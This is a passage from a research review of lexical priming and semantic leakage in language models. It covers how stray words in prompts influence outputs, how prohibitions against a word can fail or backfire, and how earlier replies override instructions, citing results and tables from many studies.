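The study's title comes from a simpler prompt, "He likes yellow. He works as a", which GPT-4o completed with "school bus driver." School buses in the United States are yellow, but a man's favourite colour hardly predicts his job. Gonen and colleagues call this kind of influence semantic leakage. In another of their examples, a man who likes koalas has eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. The literal meaning of an idiom can leak too. After a sentence in which a woman "got cold feet" about speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she hurt her ankle the next day.

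People often hurt their ankles, so that reply could be a coincidence. To measure leakage, the researchers paired each prompt with a control prompt that left out the stray concept, such as "His favorite food is" without the koalas. A program then turned the concept and the two outputs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared them. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of cases in which the output written after the stray concept is closer to that concept than the control output is, with ties counting as half:

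$$\text{Leak-Rate}=100\%\times\frac{(\text{cases where the test output is closer})+\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{ties})}{\text{all cases}}$$

If the concept has no influence, either output is equally likely to be closer to it, and the rate is 50%. A rate of 75% could mean that the concept affected half of the outputs and the other half split evenly by chance. The rate doesn't reflect how much closer an output is, so a faint association counts as much as an obvious one like eucalyptus leaves.

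Across 109 prompts and 13 GPT and Llama models, the rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the program used to measure similarity. The programs probably overstate the effect somewhat, since they gave rates of 71% to 77% for the tuned Llama 3 70B, while the average from two people who didn't know the study's purpose was 67%. The stray concept also leaked into GPT-4o's answers when it was in Chinese or Hebrew and the rest of the prompt was in English, so the effect doesn't depend on repeating the same string of letters.

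The study included five Llama base models and their tuned versions. The tuned version leaked more in every pair on all three measures of similarity. On one measure, the leakage rate rose from 69.6% to 78.1% in Llama 3 8B, but only from 70.4% to 71.5% in Llama 2 13B, which was not a statistically significant difference. If tuning simply taught models to concentrate on the request, the rates should have fallen.

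However, most of these prompts are unfinished sentences, not requests. A writer who mentions that a man likes yellow and then turns to his job may have a connection in mind, so "school bus driver" could be a sensible guess at how the text continues. The recipe prompts are better evidence because they contain a clear request to which the colour is irrelevant. Their Leak-Rates were between 58% and 74%, although they come from only five colours with ten recipes each. Requests for stories about children with names such as Coral produced similar rates. GPT-4o gave Coral a seaside town, a basket of shells and friendly crabs, but a parent who asks for such a story might be pleased with the theme.

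### When the word belongs to somebody else

A model might link koalas to a man's diet because it is inferring what that man is like. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by adding a second person. They compared the results of prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" with those of prompts in which both details are about the same man.

All nine models leaked when the concept belonged to somebody else, and four leaked more than when it belonged to the same person. The word "koalas" can therefore affect the answer about Michael's food without the models connecting the koalas with him. This doesn't entirely rule out a sensible guess about the writer's intentions, since neighbouring sentences usually belong to the same story.

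Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes seemed to respond to the oddness of the prompts. Given the instruction "Complete the sentence:", it produced conversational replies instead of continuations about a third of the time. One reply called the prompt a trick question because horses don't eat the way humans do. Chen and colleagues then told Gemini to supply only the missing words, which made its outputs easier to compare with the others but ruled out replies that challenged the prompt, which it might give in an ordinary chat.

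The researchers next tested whether a word could affect a model's guess about someone's gender. In one prompt, a person "shopped at a cosmetics store," and in another the person only "walked past" it. Other prompts mentioned a spam email about knitting or a poster for the school wrestling team. When the person only encountered something associated with women, the models guessed "female" in 34.8% of responses, compared with 14.2% for control prompts such as "Someone was walking down the street." Across all 124 gendered concepts, these chance encounters had 73% of the effect of taking part in the activity or using the shop.

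Receiving a spam email about knitting is very weak evidence of gender, so an inference about the person can hardly explain an effect this large. The control sentences aren't a perfect match, though, because in the base models even gender-neutral concepts such as swimming made female words slightly more likely when the person only came across those concepts.

### Size, tuning and emotional tone

Later findings conflict on which models leak most. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, expecting the smaller ones to leak less because they have learned fewer associations. The smallest had the lowest leakage rate in three of four comparisons, but the 3-billion-parameter model usually leaked more than the largest.

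This is partly because the 3-billion-parameter model often repeated the prompt. After a sentence about a cake with tangerine orange icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too. The smallest model tended to ignore the context instead. Whether the house in the prompt was black, green, brown or orange, it completed "She saw a" with a tree in the yard. Its low Leak-Rate therefore doesn't show that it was better at filtering out irrelevant details.

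Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, studied what they call expression leakage, in which an irrelevant sentence changes the emotional tone of the output. They put a happy, neutral or unhappy sentence before an unfinished one, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". A sentiment classifier then rated the model's continuation. They counted a case as leakage if the added sentence's emotion was more probable in this continuation than in one written without that sentence.

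The study used 60 sets of prompts written by hand and 200 that a program assembled from sentences on the web. The table gives the percentage of cases with leakage.

| Model | Hand-written, base | Hand-written, tuned | Automatic, base | Automatic, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73 | 73 | 66 | 80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75 | 67 | 64 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 65 | 61 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74 | 77 | 76 | 82 |
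| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70 | 73 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68 | 67 | 71 | 69 |

Within this one study, the effect of tuning depended on the prompts. On the automatic prompts, tuned models leaked more than base models in five of the six pairs, which agrees with Gonen and colleagues. On the hand-written prompts, tuning clearly reduced leakage in the two larger Llama models and made little difference in the other models.

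Köprü and colleagues found that larger models generally leaked less emotion, which looks like the reverse of Smilga's result. The difference isn't only between emotion and meaning, because semantic leakage on their automatic prompts also fell, from 91% to 87% to 79%, as the tuned Qwen models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On Smilga's colour prompts, one measure rose from 61% to 70% to 80% in the same three models. Köprü and colleagues allowed much longer outputs and used a setting that discourages a model from repeating earlier words. That setting may have reduced the copying that inflated the 3-billion model's score in Smilga's study. Neither trend can be taken as a general rule about model size.

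Some cases of expression leakage are also good storytelling. After "She received an angry phone call. The painting reveals", one model continued with a dark secret about the woman's husband, as many human writers would. Also, the control prompts had no added sentence. If any extra sentence tends to turn a bland continuation into a story, the output may become more emotional whatever the sentence's tone. Comparing the happy and unhappy sentences with the neutral ones would have separated the effect of tone from the effect of adding a sentence.

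Köprü and colleagues then told the tuned models to ignore any irrelevant information in the prompt. Leakage fell in some models and rose in others, including the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it rose from 75% to 86% on the automatic prompts. If the models simply responded to command form, a direct command should reduce leakage. But the command doesn't identify the irrelevant part, and a model that has to complete a passage could reasonably treat its opening sentence as relevant.

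### Keeping a secret word out of a story

The user's wishes are much clearer in an experiment that Holtzman and West report in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026). They gave a model a secret word in the system message and told it not to mention the word, refer to it or hint at it. The user's message then asked only for a short story. They tried 15 words, including "violin," "patience" and "invoice."

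None of the stories contained the secret word, but many touched on its subject. When the word was "violin," Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds an old stringed instrument, tightens the strings and picks up a bow. To measure such hints, the researchers gave a second copy of the model two stories with different secret words and asked which story went with a particular word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a harder test, the second copy read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

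The table shows the results, along with those for a stronger instruction to avoid any themes, imagery or vocabulary associated with the word.

| Model | Right story, "do not hint" | Right story, "actively avoid" | Exact word named, "do not hint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
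| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

A score far below 50% also shows that the word affected the story. When Claude Opus had to avoid everything associated with "patience," it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than ninety, so a reader looking for patience would choose the other story. The stronger instruction reduced the number of exact guesses across all seven models from 45 to 2. These results show that an instruction can reverse a word's influence without removing it. The next section covers commands that name what they forbid.

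Each score is less precise than its roughly 420 comparisons suggest, because the comparisons reuse the same 15 stories, one for each word. A few revealing stories can therefore raise a score considerably. When Holtzman and West repeated the test with 15 randomly chosen nouns, the scores of Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet fell to between 60% and 70%, still above chance.

Another condition replaced the secrecy instruction, which said not to hint at the word, with the plain statement "Your word is" followed by the word. Sonnet, Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 then scored between 97% and 100%. These scores are weak evidence of priming, because someone who supplies a word and asks for a story probably wants a story about it. The secrecy instruction lowered the score by 20 to 27 points in Sonnet, Llama and DeepSeek, and by 57 points in GPT-5.4. Opus scored 78% in both conditions.

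Secrecy may itself add to the effect. A secret word makes the prompt sound like a party game in which describing a stringed instrument without naming it would be a skilful move. Testing a prompt that mentions a violin in passing, without any secrecy, would show how much of the effect comes from the word alone.

The word's influence also depended on how many choices the task left open. With short jokes, the scores stayed close to 50%, partly because the models kept telling the same ones. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. In a story, a word in the prompt can influence the setting, characters or events. The influence could also shift to a different word. When the researchers told Llama to focus on a decoy, the score for the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy scored 71%.

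### Repeating words and answers

In the simplest kind of lexical priming, a word makes itself more likely to appear again. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a random word such as "Promotion" in front of a question about the colour of a mango. This made the word more probable as the next word of the answer in all five models they tested, one of which was instruction-tuned. These words could become 10 to 100 times as probable, but their probabilities usually started between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, so most remained unlikely. A model can therefore show reliable priming in its probabilities and still give the right answer.

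Tuning seems to change a model's answer more than it changes the underlying tendency to repeat the prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put a statement such as "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much more probable the statement became as a reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, its average log-probability per token rose by 2.11 in the base model and 2.14 in the tuned one, so each token became roughly eight times as probable in both. The increases were also similar before and after tuning in the Gemma and Mistral pairs.

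The answers differed much more. The added statement reduced the Llama base model's accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7%, while the tuned model's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. The base model may have made some of its errors by continuing the text instead of answering the question. Still, the tuned model answered correctly far more often, even though the irrelevant sentence pulled both models almost equally.

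This study may also help explain the conflicting findings on model size. As models grew, they became less likely to repeat an added opinion word for word, but the opinion did more to raise the probability of other statements on similar topics. Liu and Chu suggest that small models rely more on repeating tokens and large ones more on representations of the topic. If so, whether leakage appears to grow or shrink with size would depend on how much of a score comes from copying.

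A different experiment found a large effect of tuning on repetition. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, asked 15 models, seven base and eight tuned, to classify nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. This number is called the lag. The models' confidence in the right label was the log-probability margin:

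$$M=\log P(\text{correct label})-\log P(\text{incorrect label})$$

The gain is the margin at the fourth appearance minus the margin at the first. Base models gained between 5.04 and 6.89, which multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 150 to 1,000. Six tuned models gained between 2.05 and 3.80, while the margins of the other two fell, by 1.63 in Mistral 7B and 4.14 in Qwen2.5 14B. The number of words between appearances made no difference to base models, but most tuned models gained less when there were more. People who did the same task also benefited less when more words came in between, though repetition never made them worse.

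Some of the gains probably come from general practice. Each noun first appeared at the start of a fresh context, but by its fourth appearance the model had also seen other words with their labels. In an extra test, Ren and Wang had the Llama base model practise with the labels A and B, then swapped the labels and tested both old and new nouns. The average margin was 5.02 for the old nouns and 4.02 for the new ones, compared with 0.98 at the start of practice. Most of the improvement extended to nouns the model had not seen before, which suggests that general practice could account for much of the gains.

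Ren and Wang replaced the labels in the history with "..." to test whether the repeated noun mattered without its earlier label. The base models' average gain dropped to 0.70, about 15% of its previous value, so seeing the noun again still helped a little, but most of the gain had depended on seeing the labels. In the tuned models, the margin fell by 2.36 on average. Ren and Wang think these models treat the missing label as evidence against their earlier judgement. The long row of dots may also have made both labels seem out of place. If so, the margin would fall for new nouns too, which would be easy to test.

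Their second task is closer to lexical priming as this report defines it. The models filled gaps in sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his", after "rash" had been the answer to different sentences. By the answer's fourth appearance, its log-probability had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 in base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in tuned ones. The effect did not reverse this time, but it was again weaker in tuned models.

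Ren and Wang also looked for the parts of the models that produce the effect. Attention heads are components that let a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In two pairs of models, they picked the ten heads whose attention to a noun's earlier appearances best predicted the gain, then switched them off. As a control, they switched off ten random heads. The table shows the gain in the classification task.

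| Model | All heads on | Ten selected heads off | Ten random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 2.05 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

In the base models, the selected heads clearly caused much of the gain. The tuned models hardly depended on them, even though most of the models studied, including tuned ones, still gave extra attention to earlier appearances. Something later in the process apparently limits the effect of that attention. Ren and Wang don't determine what it is, but mention a general tendency to avoid repetition as one possibility.

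### How tuning could weaken one kind of priming and strengthen another

One of these studies found that tuning cut Llama 3 8B's gain from repetition by more than two thirds, while another found that tuning raised the model's rate of semantic leakage by about 8 points. These results point in opposite directions, but both can be right because the studies measured different things. Repetition priming concerns the same word or label coming back, whereas semantic leakage brings in a new word on the same theme, as in the reply about eucalyptus.

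*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, cited in the section on matched pairs for its results on grammar, found a similar division in conversation. Models wrote one speaker's lines in 707 dialogues between people. In all eight pairs of models, the tuned version's replies were closer in meaning to the preceding line than the untuned version's. Llama 3.2 1B's replies, for example, scored 0.027 higher than the original human replies before tuning and 0.104 higher after it, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. But tuning increased the vocabulary shared with the preceding line in four pairs and reduced it in the other four.

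Staying close to the previous speaker's meaning is usually part of good conversation, so this isn't evidence of priming by irrelevant words. The study compared the replies with unrelated lines for grammar but not for meaning. It shows that a tuned model can keep closer to the topic without reusing more of the speaker's words.

Two conjectures could explain why tuning would have this effect, though neither has been tested directly in these studies. The first is that good responses in the training data usually address the subject of the prompt without just repeating it. Training on them could strengthen the link between a prompt's subject and the reply while discouraging repetition, which might lead a model to mention eucalyptus when a prompt mentions koalas for no reason. Gonen and colleagues make the second, related suggestion that tuning rewards specific and informative answers over generic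 ones. "Eucalyptus leaves" is more specific than "pizza."

Leak-Rate might rise without a stronger association. Suppose mentioning yellow makes "school bus driver" the most probable job, but only by a small margin. A model that chooses with some randomness will often name another job, while one that always picks the most probable answer will say "school bus driver" every time. Gonen and colleagues found that Llama models generally leaked most when they always picked the most probable token. Tuning could have a similar effect if it concentrates probability on fewer answers.

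Comparing the probabilities of particular words before and after tuning would help distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities of "he" and "she," but only in base models, because the tuned models gave both words almost no probability at that point in the text. Researchers would also need copies of one model saved at successive stages of training, since the released versions don't show whether a change came from the example responses or from the later training on preferences.

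## Commands whose own words pull the other way

"Do not mention Paris" is a better test than "Make it gloomy" because the command is to leave out "Paris," but the word's presence in the prompt should by itself make it more likely to appear in the reply. The form and request accounts predict that "Paris" will become rarer, while a simple word account predicts that it will become more common.

A model that outputs "Paris" despite the command might have done so without the command. As in the invented harbour example, researchers therefore need to know how often the word appears when the prompt doesn't mention it.

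### Forbidding the expected answer

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested prohibitions on one small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study used 2,500 prompts that each had a single expected answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France or "beans" for the end of the idiom "spill the". Each prompt told the model to answer with exactly one English word. A second version of each prompt also told the model not to use the expected word anywhere in the answer.

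Rana measured the pull towards the forbidden word by how probable it was without the prohibition. For a word *X*, this quantity, which the paper calls semantic pressure, is

$$P_0=P(\text{the answer's first word is }X\mid\text{prompt without the prohibition})$$

It includes variants such as "PARIS" but not longer words such as "Parisian." The model then answered each prompt 16 times with the prohibition in place, which gave 40,000 replies.

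| *P*₀, probability without the prohibition | Prompts | Replies that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The curve that best fits these replies is

$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

If Qwen would normally answer a question with "Paris" 95% of the time (*P*₀ = 0.95), the formula predicts that it will still say "Paris" about 42% of the time when told not to. Individual prompts varied widely around this curve.

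The prohibition tended either to work very well or to do little. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model, always picking the most probable token, used the forbidden word. Where *P*₀ was at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures. If "Paris" started at 0.95, it would fall to 0.05 in a typical success and 0.76 in a typical failure. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a word has to remain probable for the prompt to count as a failure. Averaging over both groups together avoids that problem and gives a reduction of about 0.56.

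By contrast, where *P*₀ was below 0.2, the prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures. In the 942 successes it lowered the probability by only 0.02, since there was little room for it to fall. Across all 1,004 of these prompts, the changes nearly cancel out, so the word is on average about as probable as if the prompt had not mentioned it.

Priming could explain those 62 failures, but so could the hint that the prohibition gives. A model with no idea what belongs in a gap could infer from an order not to write "where" that "where" is the expected answer. Forbidding a random word as well would help separate the two explanations, because if that word also started to appear in the answers, priming would be the likely cause.

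The failures at high values of *P*₀ are ambiguous too, because the prompt's two commands are hard to reconcile. The model has to answer the question in one word without using the only correct word. If it says "Paris," it disobeys one command but obeys the other, so the failure doesn't show that it was insensitive to commands.

Across the whole dataset, the prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Some of these increases may be numerical noise, since the study counted any increase, however small. In another 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to change the answer. Similarly, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that negated prompts in general shifted the models' probabilities consistently, even though their answers were often still wrong.

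Rana also looked for where in the model successes and failures diverge. Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 layers, and the forbidden word became probable only in the last six. There, the model's attention pushed against the word, while its feed-forward networks, which process one position at a time, pushed towards it. At high values of *P*₀, the push towards the word in the final layer was stronger in failures than in successes, and the push against it was weaker.

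The model gave more attention to the forbidden word, such as "Paris," than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this attention pattern doesn't distinguish the two.

In a further test, Rana took the model's internal state from a prompt without the prohibition and inserted it into the late layers while the model processed the same prompt with the prohibition. When the prohibition had succeeded, this swap made the forbidden word more probable, as expected if the swap removed the prohibition's effect. When it had failed, the swap made the word less probable, which suggests that the prohibition had been promoting the word. However, the 250 prompts covered the range of *P*₀ evenly, so they overrepresented failures in which the prohibition backfires.

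### White bears

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that trying not to think of a white bear can bring it to mind more often. Psychologists call this ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues looked for the same effect in nine language models, five of them base models such as GPT-2.

Their 5,000 prompts each gave a topic and a prohibition, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distractor text. One prompt asked for a text about farm animals, added "Do not mention sheep," and continued with a sentence about cows and pigs. The distractor text was either on the same topic, grammatical filler with little content, or a repetition of what the prompt had already said. The researchers then measured how probable the forbidden word was as the next token. Their measure of rebound after a distractor of length ℓ is

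$$R(\ell)=\log_2 p(X\mid\ell)-\mu$$

where μ is the average of log₂ *p*(*X*) after the longest 5% of distractors. A rebound of 3 bits means that the word was eight times as probable as it was after those long distractors.

The forbidden word rebounded immediately after the prohibition in most of the models, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound, and with repetition as the distractor it showed the reverse. In the other eight models, the rebound had fallen to half its peak before the distractors reached the 25th percentile of length, although according to the paper's abstract, longer distractors intensified the effect. Added up over all lengths, Llama 3 8B's rebound was largest with text on the same topic (2.83, compared with 2.58 for filler and 0.31 for repetition), while Qwen3-14B's was largest with filler (3.64, compared with 2.33 for related text and 2.35 for repetition).

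The comparison itself is a more serious problem. A word that has just appeared in a text is usually more probable than it would be a thousand tokens later, whether the text forbids or recommends it. The measure therefore shows that the word's influence fades, but not that the prohibition made the word more likely. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares prompts with and without the prohibition, but their main results use the measure above.

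The same caution applies to their circuit tracing, in which they switched off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. Out of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the early layers mostly lowered the forbidden word's probability. The middle layers contained both the strongest suppressors, around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers, around layers 12 to 17. The amplifiers may be heads that promote any recently mentioned word. Repeating the test with "Do mention sheep" would show whether their effect depends on the prohibition.

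Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) included the missing comparisons in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They combined 17 concepts, such as white bears and knives, with requests like "Describe an arctic environment." They gave Llama 3.1 8B each request alone and with different additions.

| Addition to the request | Replies that mentioned the concept |
|---|---|
| "Include white bear in the description." | 48.3% |
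| None | 10.0% |
| "Do not mention flowers." | 12.3% |
| "Do not mention white bear." | 0% |

Two of the additions contain the words "white bear" and a command, yet their results are at opposite extremes. The presence of content words alone cannot explain this. However, the exact zero may be an artifact, because the researchers excluded replies that broke the prohibition from some analyses, and it is unclear from the paper whether this was one of them.

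The replies that obeyed the prohibition were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to the plain request, by 0.012 on the researchers' similarity scale (95% interval 0.003 to 0.021). Forbidding the concept by description, without naming it, had an effect of the same size. This could be a weak form of semantic leakage, or it could result from avoiding the concept, since someone who has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might write about chopping instead.

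The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The signal was strongest when they asked for the concept, weaker when they forbade it, and weakest when they didn't mention it. In a full white-bear effect, the signal would have been strongest when they forbade the concept.

The party game Taboo makes avoiding words harder, because it forbids the ones a player would most like to use. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested how often two models avoided the forbidden words, and others with the same root, when describing the target words on 194 Italian Taboo cards. Gemma 3 4B avoided them in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't reveal the forbidden words, and in 91.2% when the prompt listed and prohibited them. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 24.7% to 72.2%, and to 97.4%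 when it could reason before answering.

If naming the words had a priming effect here, the command easily outweighed it. These results are much better than Qwen's in Rana's study, probably because a Taboo player can describe a word in many ways, while Rana's prompts with a high *P*₀ usually had only one good answer.

### Thinking about aquariums

A prohibition can also affect a model's activations without changing its reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) looked for such effects in Claude models made by Anthropic, where the study was done. The prompts told a model to write a given sentence and nothing else. One version added "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence," and another added "Don't think about aquariums." The model wrote the same sentence either way, so any difference had to be in its activations.

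To detect the idea of aquariums, Lindsey recorded the activations produced by the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The resulting list of numbers served as a signature of the concept. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations matched this signature while the model wrote the sentence. He used 50 words and 50 sentences, and took the match with the signatures of unrelated words as a baseline.

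All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most still represented it above the baseline, so a trace of the word remained, as it did in Ramnauth and Scassellati's study. In recent models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, where the model settles on its next token, but in the Claude 3 models it was still above the baseline at that layer. A word can be active inside a model without having much effect on what the model writes.

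Lindsey also replaced the order with a promise: "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded." Another version threatened punishment. The difference in how strongly the model represented aquariums under the promise and the threat was very similar to the difference between "think" and "don't think." Neither sentence is an imperative, so the model doesn't need a command to think about aquariums to represent them more strongly. This is direct evidence against a simple account in which the model responds to the command form.

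Several control prompts make it unlikely that the result comes from the positive associations of "rewarded," an explanation that would fit the word account. In one, the user told the model it would be rewarded or punished if "I" (the user) thought about aquariums while the model wrote. Others read "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums." With these prompts, the gap between the positive and negative versions in Opus 4.1 was much smaller or disappeared. Changing "you" to "I" in the promise keeps almost all its words but removes the model's reason to think about aquariums.

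The request account explains this pattern best, since the order and the promise both give the model a reason to do something, and the remarks about the user do not. But every prompt also contained commands to write the sentence and add nothing else, so the experiment shows only that a statement can work like an order in a prompt that already contains orders. It measured activations, not written replies, so it doesn't show that a promised reward would change a reply as much as an order would.

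### Earlier replies that contradict the instruction

A prompt can also work against its own instruction by showing the model a different way to reply. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told a model, for example, to answer every question with "USA." They then inserted up to 50 questions, each with an assistant reply of "EU" that the model had not written. At the next question, the model could follow the instruction or continue the pattern.

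They tested 13 models with 16 instructions. Some, like the one above, required a fixed reply. Others set a task, such as translating each question into Russian after a series of French translations. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over conversations with 1 to 50 contradictory replies.

| Model | Fixed reply | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
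| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

Compliance ranged from 1% to 99% across models with fixed replies, but from 4% to 70% with tasks. The models' scores on a difficult science test did not reliably predict which would follow the instruction. Reasoning before answering greatly increased compliance in the two models tested with and without it. Hermes-4's compliance rose from 2% to 68% with fixed replies and from 4% to 60% with tasks, though the model sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one.

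The content of the instruction also mattered. Averaged over the fixed replies about helpfulness and the shape of the earth, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the required sentence was true or expressed a love of being helpful, but only 6% of the time when it was false or expressed a hatred of being helpful. Grammatical form can't explain this difference because the instructions had the same form. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 1 percentage point.

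Continuing such a pattern differs from lexical priming, which doesn't depend on a word's role in the prompt. In these conversations "EU" always appears as the assistant's reply to a question, and the model can learn from the sequence that the assistant responds this way. One possible mechanism involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier passage like the current one and make whatever followed it more likely.

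The conversations with fixed replies can't fully separate continuing a type of reply from repeating a word, because seeing "EU" 50 times could also prime a model to write it. The translation tasks are better evidence that models continue a type of reply, since each French reply contained different words, yet models often went on to write French instead of Russian. A control for the fixed-reply version could have measured priming by putting "EU" in the user's questions the same number of times and leaving it out of the assistant's replies.

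Repetition seems to add to the pressure. In a follow-up with three models, Camassa and Shiller asked for a one-word label for each question. The models had to read the question to choose a label, but the labels repeated the same few words, and the models were about as easily swayed as with fixed replies. When told to write varied facts about a set topic unrelated to the question, the models resisted the pattern at least as well as in the other tasks. Variety in the replies therefore seemed to matter more than whether the model had to engage with the question.

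The pattern could also be evidence of what the user wants. A user who receives "EU" 50 times and keeps asking questions without complaint has apparently accepted that answer. Another "EU" may then be a reasonable guess, so these failures are hard to use as evidence against the request account.

### Prohibitions in long conversations

A model's earlier replies can have a similar effect even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules near the start of a session about a faulty web application. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. The table shows how often the report followed five of the rules. Each figure is based on 30 sessions.

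| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5 397B, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5 397B, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a set marker | 100% | 100% | 47% | 33% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 53% | 100% | 93% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

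Gamage concludes that models become less likely to follow prohibitions over a long conversation but keep following requirements. The rule against bullet points fits this conclusion, but two other rules don't. Compliance with the rule against "however" never fell below 90% in either model, even though the rule put the forbidden word into the conversation, and Qwen often left out the required closing marker. A third model, Gemma 4 31B, followed every rule in every session of this kind.

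A more plausible explanation is that the rules against bullet points and code blocks conflict with how these models usually format a technical report. Each lapse also gives the model another example to continue, just as each reply with the incident number makes the next reply more likely to include it. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out this self-reinforcement. The experiment also doesn't show how often the models would have written "however" without the rule, so the ban on it may have been easy to follow.

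When a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, models sometimes follow the prohibition. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models sets of rules that no reply could satisfy completely. In one type of conflict, the models obeyed a prohibition and broke a requirement. In another, they included something concrete and broke a more abstract rule about what to avoid.

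### Negation without a forbidden word

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 tuned models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the most recent in these studies. They asked for short answers of an exact length and worded the requirement in different ways. None of the wordings forbids the number it names, such as "eight" for an eight-word answer, so the study can show whether negation causes trouble when priming doesn't work against the command. The table gives the average for 11 of the models on 100 tasks.

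| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly eight words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than eight words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight." | 28.9% |

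"Do not use more or fewer" did about 10 points worse than the positive order, so some of the trouble with prohibitions may not come from a forbidden word. But negation alone isn't the cause, because "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the positive order. As with the coding rule in the AGENTS.md study, all the versions are imperatives with the same requirement, so the command form can't explain the 21-point range.

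Zhan and colleagues also tried two longer instructions without negation on nine of the models, to test the effects of length and of placing the number late in the sentence. The original command produced the right length in 54.9% of answers, compared with 48.2% for "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words" and 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight". Both longer instructions are statements, so grammatical mood could explain part of the drop from the original command, but not the 11.5-point difference between the two statements.

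## Instructions that are irrelevant, misleading or nonsensical

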